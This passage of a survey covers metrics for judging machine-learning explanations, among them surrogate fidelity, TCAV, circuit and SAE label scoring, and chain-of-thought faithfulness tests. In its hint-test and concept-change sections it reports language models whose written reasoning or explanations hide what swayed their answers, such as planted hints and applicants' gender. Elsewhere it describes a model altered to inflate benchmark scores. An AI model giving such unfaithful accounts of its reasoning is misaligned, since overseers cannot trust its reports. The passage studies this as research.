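Replacing the generated inputs with real ones gives the average distance from real data. The table shows results on California housing data for ordinary networks and for networks that also learned to generate realistic inputs. ECCCo is Altmeyer and colleagues' own method. The Wachter method looks for a valid example close to the original input.

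| Networks | Method | Unfaithfulness (lower is better) | Distance from real data (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Ordinary | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary | Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Also generate inputs | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Also generate inputs | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Also generate inputs | Wachter | 1.71 | 0.99 |

For the ordinary networks, ECCCo's examples were the most faithful by this metric but the least realistic. Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that these networks had learned an unrealistic picture of the data, which a faithful example should expose.

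But a classifier only has to separate classes, and may not represent what typical members of each class look like. If the bank's score is income minus debt, the generating procedure keeps raising income and lowering debt without limit. An income of 500 with no debt would count as more faithful than an income of 50 with a debt of 20, although both fit the rule equally well. Altmeyer and colleagues report that ECCCo sometimes overshoots if it is not properly restrained. Their metric also needs gradients, so it cannot assess explanations of decision trees.

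Realism is not always desirable. *ExSum* (2022) describes a useful counterfactual example that contains random typing errors. The text is unlike normal writing, but it shows the reader that typing errors alter the model's output.

### Agreement and accuracy of surrogate models

A surrogate model is supposed to imitate another model, so the basic metric is agreement, the share of inputs to which both give the same label. For numerical outputs, the usual metric is

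R² = 1 − (average squared difference between surrogate and model) / (variance of the model's outputs)

An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always giving the model's average output.

Accuracy compares the surrogate's answers with the correct answers rather than with the model's. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a surrogate agrees with it on 95. The surrogate is right on 85 cases if all five disagreements fall on cases the model got right, and on 95 if they all fall on the model's errors. A surrogate meant to explain the model should reproduce its errors too, so the higher accuracy does not make it a better explanation.

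Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92, but against the real costs the network scored 0.87, an ordinary linear model 0.78 and the surrogate only 0.67. The gap between the two linear models is suspiciously large. If both were best fits and all the figures came from the same large sample, adding a linear correction to the network would raise its score from 0.87 to 0.98, which is hard to believe for such a simple fix. Differences in fitting or testing probably account for part of the gap.

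Eshbaugh's test on California house prices shows the distinction more convincingly. He trained the models on the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's agreement with the network was about 0.65 both in that range and in the richest tenth, but it predicted prices worse than the network in the middle range and better in the richest tenth.

Agreement also depends on the inputs. If a bank's model rejects 95% of applicants, a surrogate that rejects everyone agrees with it 95% of the time without explaining how it decides. For surrogates that imitate a model near one input, the evaluator has to define "near". *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) draws 50,000 artificial inputs within a fixed radius of that input and measures the typical difference between the surrogate's output and the model's. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) found that the local agreement of linear surrogates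 and ordinary decision trees fell sharply as the explained network became more complex.

A surrogate can score well on average fidelity and still miss a serious fault in the model it explains. Suppose a medical model underestimates risk by 1 unit for 6% of patients, and its outputs have a variance of 2. A surrogate that misses this fault but is otherwise perfect has an average squared error of about 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.056, so its R² is still 0.97.

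In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) checked for such faults separately. They trained eight models to predict the outcome of strokes and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a reversed risk factor. The language model GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, wrote surrogates with a higher average R² than an analyst's (0.976 vs. 0.959) but more terms (a median of 128 vs. 42). It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A program written specifically to look for these kinds of flaws found all 24.

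GPT-6 Astra's other reports were less reliable. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check, mostly because the effect was real but small, and 15% of the total did not appear in the model. GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the unaltered models. Only 11% of these held in later patients, compared with 6% of random pairs. An accurate description of a model includes any noise the model has learned, so a relationship can be reported correctly and still not hold in later patients.

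### The same outputs from different reasoning

Perfect agreement between a surrogate's outputs and the model's does not show that the two work the same way. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that any random forest can be converted into a single decision tree that gives the same output for every input. The forest combines the votes of many trees, while the single tree applies one series of tests, so they reach the same outputs by different procedures.

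In practice, evaluators test agreement on a sample, so the surrogate and the model may differ more outside it. If everyone in the sample with a high income also owns a house, a surrogate that uses only house ownership can match a model that uses only income, but the two will disagree about high earners who rent. *How do I fool you?* (2019) deliberately exploited this kind of gap by building a model that used race and gender, then constructing explanations that agreed closely with the model's outputs without mentioning either.

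One remedy is to compare the features that the surrogate and the model use. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) did this for 12 methods that simplify a random forest, using 11 kinds of simulated data and 67 real or previously published datasets. No method was best on every criterion. In two of the simulations, the method that picks the forest's most typical tree gave the closest match to the forest's use of features but the poorest match to its predictions.

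Using the same features is still weak evidence of the same reasoning, since "income minus debt" and "income plus debt" use the same two. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) describes a stricter comparison called internal fidelity, which measures how similar the two models' attributions are. It would distinguish the two formulas because the attributions for debt would have opposite signs. But the weaknesses of the attribution method also affect the comparison.

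### Testing concepts

Concepts differ from pixels in that they mean something on their own and recur across many inputs, according to DFKI's *Categorization Scheme*, the website that accompanies the review by Dembinsky and colleagues. To find the direction in a network's activity that corresponds to stripes, a researcher collects striped pictures and random ones and fits a linear classifier that separates the activity they cause in one layer. TCAV, a widely used method from 2018, then computes

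TCAV score = the share of a class's pictures for which a small step in the concept's direction raises the class score

A score of 1 for stripes and zebras is not decisive, because a meaningless direction can also score 1. If the part of the network after this layer is linear, a step in a given direction changes the network's output for zebra by the same amount for every picture, so almost every direction, including a random one, scores either 0 or 1.

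A significance test deals with this by comparing the concept with random concepts. The researcher finds the direction for stripes several times, using different random pictures for contrast each time, and also finds directions for "concepts" that are just sets of random pictures. Suppose stripes score 1 in all ten runs, while ten random concepts score 1 five times and 0 five times. A t-test, which compares two averages relative to how much the scores vary, gives t = 3.0 and a p-value of about 0.015, so chance alone would seldom produce such a difference.

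However, if the researcher tests 20 concepts at the usual threshold of 0.05, one is likely to pass by luck. A standard correction divides the threshold by 20, giving 0.0025, and the stripes concept no longer passes without more runs. Passing is also little evidence of importance, because TCAV counts how often the score rises and ignores by how much. It doesn't prove that the direction represents stripes either, since the striped pictures may share something else, such as high contrast.

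Concept completeness asks whether a set of concepts is enough to account for the model's performance:

completeness = (accuracy using only the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing)

To measure the first term, the evaluator trains a small network to rebuild the layer's activity from the concept scores, then runs the rest of the original model on the rebuilt activity. If this gives 80% accuracy on a yes-or-no task where the original model reaches 90% and guessing gives 50%, completeness is (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.75.

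Completeness also needs a comparison with random concepts. In a layer of 512 units, the positions along 512 random directions are almost always enough to rebuild the activity exactly, so completeness is 1 even though none of the directions means anything. A set of ten concepts is impressive only if it does much better than ten random directions. Like ROAR, completeness measures what information is available, so if zebras always stand on grass, a "grass" concept may restore the accuracy of a model that responds only to stripes.

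### Methods that optimize their own metrics

Many explanation methods directly optimize the metrics later used to evaluate them. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) defines the objective for a surrogate as optimizing a combination of faithfulness and simplicity, both of which are also standard metrics. *CounterFlowNet* trains its generator with a reward for validity, proximity, sparsity and closeness to real data. Lowering the weight on closeness to real data worsened that score but improved proximity and sparsity. A comparison with other methods therefore partly reflects the weights the developers chose.

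The overlap between a method and the metric used to judge it can be less obvious. Furman and colleagues measured closeness to real data with a normalizing flow, a type of statistical model. PPCEF, one of the two best methods on that metric, also uses one to find its counterfactual examples. Similarly, ECCCo penalizes a quantity closely related to its inventors' unfaithfulness metric.

Optimizing a metric does no harm if the metric is the goal itself. A counterfactual example must be valid to be true, so a method should aim for validity. A surrogate's agreement with the original model can also be tested fairly on inputs that weren't used to fit the surrogate. The risk arises when the metric is only a proxy for the goal. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

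Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores can be inflated without changing the explanations. They added a detector to a model that classifies film reviews. If the detector classified an input as a complete review, the original model answered as usual. If it classified the input as a review with the important words removed, or as those words alone, the altered model returned whatever confidence would improve the score. For one explanation method, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, with no change in the predictions or explanations for complete reviews. Even randomly chosen words scored 0.65, well above the 0.38 for LIME on the unaltered model.

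Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, kept the model fixed and optimized the explanations. They note that a model has no access to the correct labels when it is tested, whereas computing a faithfulness metric usually requires only the model, the input and the explanation. Since all of these are available, a program can search for the explanation with the best score.

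Zhou and Shah's program ranks the words in a sentence to maximize comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. It builds the ranking one position at a time and keeps the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step. This took 4.4 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME. Zhou and Shah ask why, if the metric represents quality, anyone should use a method that does not optimize it.

To check whether the search had merely exploited the metric, they ran tests that it had not optimized for. In one, they trained models on texts with planted clues, such as an added sentence that gave away the label, and measured what share of the planted words the explanation ranked at the top.

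| Method | Optimized score (higher is better) | Words removed before the label changes (lower is better) | Planted sentence found (higher is better) | Planted word swaps found (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.72 | 25% | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.65 | 28% | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.58 | 36% | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.47 | 41% | 0.79 | 0.40 |

The search did well overall, which suggests that optimization had not ruined its explanations. The second metric supports this only weakly, because it also removes words in order of importance. Planted clues give a better test because the answer is hidden from the search, and the search's lead was less consistent on them. It did best when the model relied on an added sentence in texts with one of the two labels, which Zhou and Shah attribute to the similarity between that set-up and the optimized metric. They also added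 noise to the rankings, since an explanation that exploited quirks of the model should lose its advantage quickly. The search's rankings deteriorated slightly faster than the others on two metrics but stayed ahead.

Improving a score on one metric does not always improve scores on others. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) trained language models to score higher on particular faithfulness metrics for written reasoning. The targeted score usually rose, but scores on a different kind of faithfulness metric did not rise consistently.

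Counterfactual examples can also be tested on classifiers that the method could not optimize against. The oracle score in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) checks whether two independently trained classifiers also assign the example to the desired class. This guards against examples that exploit a quirk of one model. However, the score is better evidence of realism than of faithfulness. If the bank's model has a real quirk, such as approving anyone who reports a debt of exactly 7, a faithful example may reveal it and score poorly because the independent classifiers don't share that quirk.

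Zhou and Shah would ultimately judge explanations by whether they make a measurable difference to a practical task, such as finding a false clue that a model relies on. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose keeping automated metrics but first checking, for each task, that people perform better with explanations that score better.

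## Metrics for written explanations and for accounts of a model's internals

A program can check a counterfactual example by running the model once. A sentence such as "The application failed because the debt is too high" is harder to check, because it has no fixed format and gives its reasons in everyday words. Researchers usually test such an explanation by changing the model's input or its written reasoning, then comparing the stated reasons with what influenced the output.

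### Changing the input

Atanasova and colleagues introduced a simple version in 2023. A program inserts a random word into the input. If the answer changes and the new explanation doesn't mention the word, it fails. However, random words often make little sense in context, and explanations tend to refer to ideas that a text can express in many ways, such as a person's age.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) therefore changed whole concepts. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. The model's explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

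Their test has four steps:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed.
2. The model under test answers each version 50 times. The concept's effect is the distance between the two distributions of answers, which is 0 if they are identical.
3. The second language model reads the explanations and records how often they cite each concept as an influence.
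4. Faithfulness is the correlation, across the concepts in the question, between effect and citation rate.

One question described a rich man checking an oven's temperature and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asked which was "generally incompetent". GPT-4o's results were:

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Citation rate |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
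| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The plain correlation is −0.5. The published score is −0.34 because Matton and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all the questions, which pulls each score towards the others. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and cited the question's ambiguity. Without the information about wealth, it often chose the man who asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous, so ambiguity was not the whole reason it answered "undetermined". Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model decline to judge when a question mentions social groups.

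On 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The ranking is uncertain, since the 90% interval for GPT-3.5 on the social bias questions ran from 0.42 to 1.00. The score does not measure what an explanation leaves out. GPT-3.5 had the best score on social bias, but its explanations hid biased choices more often than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o's explanations more often hid the effect of safety training.

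Redundant information can make these scores misleading too. If an applicant's hobbies reveal her gender, deleting the word "woman" may not change the model's output, and an explanation that truthfully cites gender will then score lower. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several concepts at once.

The model can also propose the change itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks a model to edit an input so that its answer would be different, then runs the model on the edited input to check whether the answer changes. This applies the validity test for counterfactual examples to the model's prediction about its own behavior.

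### Planting a hint

In a hint test, the experimenter adds an influence and so knows what the explanation should mention. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model first answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then answered each question again with each of six hints towards the same wrong option. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed the answer was B. If the model switched to the hinted option, Young counted it as influenced and checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

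The 41,832 runs produced 10,276 influenced answers. The share with an acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge of what counted. Young also used a second procedure, which searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other language models:

| Hint | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, keywords and three judges |
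|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A model that writes "The professor says B, but let me work it out" and then settles on B passes the first check and may fail the second. The choice of check also affects rankings, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the keyword procedure (98.9%) and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4 (68.3%). A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), adds that keywords alone gave 74.4% overall on the same 10,276 cases, compared with 82.6% for the full procedure and 69.7%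 for Claude Sonnet 4.

Results from different studies are even harder to compare. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's study but 39% in an earlier one by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025). Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model.

By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but there may be a simpler explanation. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply has little room for reasons. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

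Some cases counted as influenced by a hint may not have been, because adding any text to a question can change a close decision. Each hint appeared in 5,976 runs. If the models chose the target answer for unrelated reasons in 2% of these runs, that would account for about 120 of the 650 cases counted for the "earlier answer" hint, and in those cases the models would have had no influence to acknowledge. A control with irrelevant added text would show how often this happens.

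If the hint did change the answer, a failed hint test shows that the explanation left out that influence. The stated reasons may still have mattered, since a hint can tip a decision that was already close. Failure also isn't evidence of an intention to hide the hint. A pass shows only that the explanation mentioned this one influence. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) add in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the test works only on models that hints can sway. As models get better at resisting hints, fewer cases remain to score.

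### Comparing attributions and editing the reasoning

CC-SHAP, a metric by Parcalabescu and Frank, compares how much a model's answer and its explanation each depend on the input words. It computes Shapley values for these words, once for the answer and once for the explanation, and measures how similar the two sets are. If "woman" has 60% of the attribution for the answer and 5% for the explanation, the score is low. But an explanation can depend on a word without giving it as a reason. An explanation that calls the nursing applicant "she" depends on "woman", so the two sets may match even though the explanation never cites gender.

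Lanham and colleagues (2023) edited the model's written reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. They used four kinds of edit:

- Early answering cuts the reasoning short and asks for the answer.
- Adding mistakes inserts an error and lets the model continue from there.
- Filler tokens replace the reasoning with dots.
- Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning but keeps its meaning.

For the first three, an unchanged answer counts against the reasoning, because the answer apparently didn't depend on it. Paraphrasing preserves the reasoning's meaning, so a changed answer counts against it, because something other than the meaning must have affected the answer.

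Suppose a model writes, "Income of 40 minus debt of 20 is 20, which is below 30, so reject." An experimenter changes the written result from 20 to 35, and the model still rejects the applicant. The written result evidently did not determine the answer. But the model may have noticed the inserted error, or it may have done the same calculation internally, in which case the original text described its method correctly. Failing this test therefore shows that the model did not need the text, but the text may still be accurate.

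*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) uses a faithfulness test for explanations written after the answer. The model's explanation is rewritten as little as possible to support a different answer, and the model answers the question again with the rewritten explanation in view. If it switches answers, the original explanation counts as faithful. A model that adopts whatever answer the text supports would always pass, whether or not its original explanation was faithful.

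Across four models and six benchmarks, the rewriting test and a combination of three other tests gave conflicting labels to about half of the explanations. The cut-off may have contributed to the disagreement, because Dhaini and colleagues labelled only the top quarter of explanations on the combined metric as faithful. If three quarters of the explanations passed the rewriting test, at least half would have to receive conflicting labels.

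*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tests metrics on explanations whose faithfulness is known. It changes the facts a model relies on, mainly by putting new ones in the prompt. For example, one copy of a model answers as if Rihanna were a researcher, and another as if she were a lawyer. Both answer "No" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons, so the explanation "She is a researcher" is faithful only to the first copy. A metric succeeds if it scores the faithful explanation strictly higher than the unfaithful one. The table shows success rates on two of the four tasks, where random scores would succeed half the time.

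| Test | Facts, Qwen2.5-7B | Facts, Gemma-2-9B | Counting, Qwen2.5-7B | Counting, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| CC-SHAP on reasoning | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

No metric beat 0.5 reliably across all tasks and models. Paraphrasing came closest, with a significant lead in five of eight comparisons, but never exceeded 0.61. The word-insertion test scored 0.000 throughout, but this makes it look worse than it is. The test gives only a pass or a fail, so two explanations often tie, and Zaman and Srivastava count ties as failures. The results also depend on whether the edits worked, and their own check suggested that the edits often failed on a further task, about analogies.

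### Scoring the label of a neuron or feature

Other explanations describe parts of the model. A neuron is a unit whose activation changes as the model processes text. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that represents a layer's activity using a few active features from a large dictionary. They then give a language model the passages that most activate a feature, and it generates a label such as "dogs".

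To score a label, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) gave it to another language model, the simulator, which predicted the feature's activation on every word of a new text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Suppose a feature responds to animals:

| | The | dog | chased | a | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Predicted from "dogs" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
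| Predicted from "animals" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The label "dogs" scores 0.75 and "animals" scores 0.98. The two labels would score the same on a text that mentioned dogs but no other animals, so the comparison depends on the text used.

Predicting every word is expensive. Detection tests only whether a passage contains what the label describes, while fuzzing marks some words and tests whether the label fits them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that Delphi, software from the research group EleutherAI, cut the cost about 150-fold by using detection and open models.

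These shortcuts can reveal the correct answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 features of the small language model GPT-2. The software had marked an average of 3.6 words in passages where the feature was inactive and 1.9 where it was active. A rule that counted the marks without using the label reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models given the label. The rule relied on information about how many marks the inactive passages had, but a version without that information still reached 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

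This doesn't show that the language models used the shortcut. When Chen removed the cue, the accuracy of the one model tested hardly changed, and there was no evidence that published rankings were wrong. But a score of 0.84 means little if a rule that ignores the label can beat it. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule's score next to every score, and comparing each label with one taken from a different feature. On ordinary passages cut at random points, one scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the actual activations when given the right label and 0.013 when given a wrong one, a difference that is evidence about the label.

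A good label also doesn't show that the model uses the feature. Chen cites two 2026 studies in which SAEs trained on random networks, or given random feature directions, scored nearly as well as ordinary ones. A random network can contain a unit that responds to dogs, and "dogs" would be a correct label for it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) therefore reports two scores. The input score tests whether texts written to fit the label activate the feature. For the output score, the researchers separately amplify the feature and two random ones, and a language model picks which of the three resulting texts fits the label. A feature that detects dogs but has no effect on what the model writes could pass the first test and fail the second.

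SAEBench, the standard benchmark for SAEs, evaluates more than labels. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), it compares how well SAEs reconstruct the original activity, separate different features, yield interpretable features and detect known concepts, and its results vary with design choices such as dictionary size. The same paper finds that the set-up of the scoring procedure explains most of the variation in label scores. A difference in label scores between two SAEs is therefore hard to interpret unless both were scored with the same procedure. SAEBench avoids the mark-counting shortcut because its passages have no marks.

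### Scoring a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, or of the connections between them, that is said to perform a task. To test one, a researcher ablates everything outside it, which means replacing those activations with zeros, averages or values from other inputs. Then

faithfulness = (score of the circuit − score of the ablated model) / (score of the full model − score of the ablated model)

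If the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0 and the circuit 3.4, faithfulness is 3.4/4.0 = 85%. If a milder ablation left the ablated model at 2.0 and the circuit still scored 3.4, faithfulness would be (3.4 − 2.0)/(4.0 − 2.0) = 70%.

A faithful circuit can still omit components that matter. Suppose two components, A and B, can each do the whole task, so the model scores 4.0 if either works and 0 if neither does. The loan applicant's salary and savings are related in the same way. The circuit {A} has a faithfulness of 100%, but it doesn't show that B is a backup.

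A completeness test checks for such omissions. A circuit is complete if removing any group of its components has the same effect on the circuit as on the full model. Removing A leaves the full model at 4.0 but takes the circuit {A} to 0, so {A} is incomplete. The circuit {A, B} passes because its score equals the full model's whichever components the researcher removes.

Minimality requires every component to contribute. Formally, a component contributes if removing it changes the score after some others have been removed. Removing only A from {A, B} changes nothing, but removing A after B lowers the score from 4.0 to 0, so A belongs in the circuit. Checking every possible group is impractical for large circuits, and many papers report the size instead. *MechRL* (2026), for example, counts connections and compares circuits at equal faithfulness. It also checks that removing the circuit from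 the full model destroys the behaviour and that a random circuit of the same size does badly, as in the comparisons with random concepts.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, uses six groups of tests because the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size and measured how often the one that reproduced the model's behaviour less well on new inputs had the higher faithfulness score. On one task from InterpBench, a benchmark whose networks contain a known circuit, this happened for 4.5% of pairs when ablated values were replaced with values from other inputs, 9.9% with averages and 18.2% with zeros. Ablation with zeros probably does worst because it creates activity the network never normally produces, like the black patches in image tests. No altered circuit scored higher than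 the known one on that task, but some did elsewhere.

Researchers can detect such errors in models whose circuits are already known. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) names InterpBench, Tracr and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) as the main resources for testing faithfulness and whether methods recover known circuits. It adds a benchmark of artificial proofs that keep the same rules but vary the wording and number of steps.

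Varying the wording of test prompts matters because a circuit may fit only the examples used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) kept 5% of GPT-2's connections in a circuit for working out which person a sentence refers to. A circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. Its faithfulness was already poor on the two-person sentences, so the drop is weak evidence about good circuits.

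### When a language model replaces the person

Many of these metrics use a language model to read text, so it is debatable whether they still count as functionality-grounded. The argument for counting them is that a program can run the whole test without human subjects. The argument against is that functionality-grounded evaluation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim described it, relies on a formal definition of quality, and asking a language model whether an explanation is "useful" does not provide one. The model imitates a participant in a human-grounded study, so the quality of its score depends on how closely it matches human judgment.

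The first answer works better when the program can check the language model's output against a fact. When a simulator predicts activations from a label, the program can compare them with the real activations. If the predictions are accurate, the label contained useful information, whether or not a person could have used it. A rating can only be checked against people's ratings.

Mayne and colleagues provide a case of the first kind. A model answers a question, for instance whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Five other language models then predict its answer for a real patient who differs in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The metric is

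normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the predictors' accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. In 5 to 15% of cases, however, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women and explained that it would avoid active measures when the numbers were equal, but it swerved when the genders were swapped.

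These gains don't necessarily mean that models report their own reasoning. When the explanation came from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from between 30% and 36%. Another model's explanation therefore provided about nine tenths of the benefit. The rest is better evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves.

People may benefit much less from explanations than language models do. Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with yes-or-no questions in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Explanations raised a weaker language model's prediction accuracy by about 0.30 and a stronger one's by about 0.15. For 28 people, accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The language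 model's predictions matched people's about 60% of the time on the questions people answered, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The gains are not fully comparable because the people saw explanations from GPT-4 only, while the language models judged three explainers. The language models also seem to have been allowed to decline to predict, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often. These differences explain the low agreement less easily, since it concerns the same questions.

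A language model can rate explanations much as people do even when the explanations affect its performance differently. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 people with 38 runs each of GPT-4o and a Mistral model, all using explanations to identify iris flowers. The three groups' ratings of understandability did not differ significantly for LIME or for explanations that showed similar flowers. But people identified the flowers more accurately with an explanation than without one, while GPT-4o's accuracy hardly varied. The published test statistic is what would result if all but one of GPT-4o's 114 accuracy scores were identical. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models cannot yet replace human judges. Running one model 38 times is also far from equivalent to testing 38 participants, because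 the near-identical scores contain almost none of the variation between people that a human study is meant to measure.

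## How the metrics are classified

Surveys sort functional metrics into groups so that an evaluator does not have to search through hundreds of formulas. Some surveys group metrics by the property they measure, others by how the metrics work, and others by which step between explanation and reader the metrics assess.

### Sorting by property

The simplest scheme, from the 2021 survey *Evaluating the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations* by Zhou, Gandomi and colleagues, uses two main properties, interpretability (people can understand the explanation) and fidelity (the explanation describes the model accurately). Interpretability divides into clarity (the explanation is unambiguous), parsimony (it is short and simple) and broadness (it applies generally). Fidelity divides into soundness (the explanation is true) and completeness (it covers everything the model does).

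Four of these five finer properties come from *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020). Zhou and colleagues added the fifth, broadness, because psychological research found that people favour simple explanations that apply widely. They assigned 17 metrics to the five properties. Metrics for surrogate models and examples mostly measured parsimony, while metrics for attributions mostly measured soundness. Clarity, broadness and completeness had few metrics of any kind.

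Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, divided the quality of an explanation into twelve properties, which they call the Co-12:

| Concerns | Property | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | The explanation is true of the model |
| Content | Completeness | It covers the model's behaviour |
| Content | Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations |
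| Content | Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Content | Contrastivity | It accounts for this output as opposed to another |
| Content | Covariate complexity | Its features make sense to people |
| Presentation | Compactness | It is short |
| Presentation | Composition | Its format and organization are clear |
| Presentation | Confidence | It includes accurate probabilities |
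| User | Context | It is relevant to the user's needs |
| User | Coherence | It agrees with what people know and believe |
| User | Controllability | The user can interact with it |

For the review behind this scheme, Nauta and colleagues searched paper titles from twelve leading computer science conferences, held between 2014 and 2020, for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". The search, made in May 2021, found 606 papers. They kept 361, of which 312 introduced a new explanation method. One in three of those 312 papers supported the method only with examples that looked convincing, and one in five included a user study.

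One in five is well above the 0.7% found by Suh and colleagues and the 11% found by Moshkovitz and colleagues. The populations differ because Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method. They also read the papers instead of searching abstracts. Their search would have missed *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the 2018 paper that introduced weight randomization, because its title contains none of the search words. Later papers that used weight randomization could still have brought the test into the review.

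### Sorting by procedure or by stage

Quantus, a software library with 27 metrics for attributions, sorts them into six groups: faithfulness, robustness, complexity, localization, randomization and axiomatic. As Dembinsky and colleagues point out, only the first three are properties, while the others describe procedures. Localization metrics compare an attribution with a marked region, randomization metrics scramble something, and axiomatic metrics check mathematical conditions. *XAI Evaluation Metrics* (2023), a review of 80 metrics, also groups several of its metrics by method and does not classify them by property.

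*A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Speith and Langer, 2023) classifies metrics by which of three stages they assess. First, an explanation method provides information. Second, the information helps someone understand the system. Third, that understanding serves a further aim, such as justified trust or better decisions. The paper also separates computed metrics from those that need human participants, which gives six categories. Using an earlier review, Speith and Langer found examples for every category except computed metrics for the further aims.

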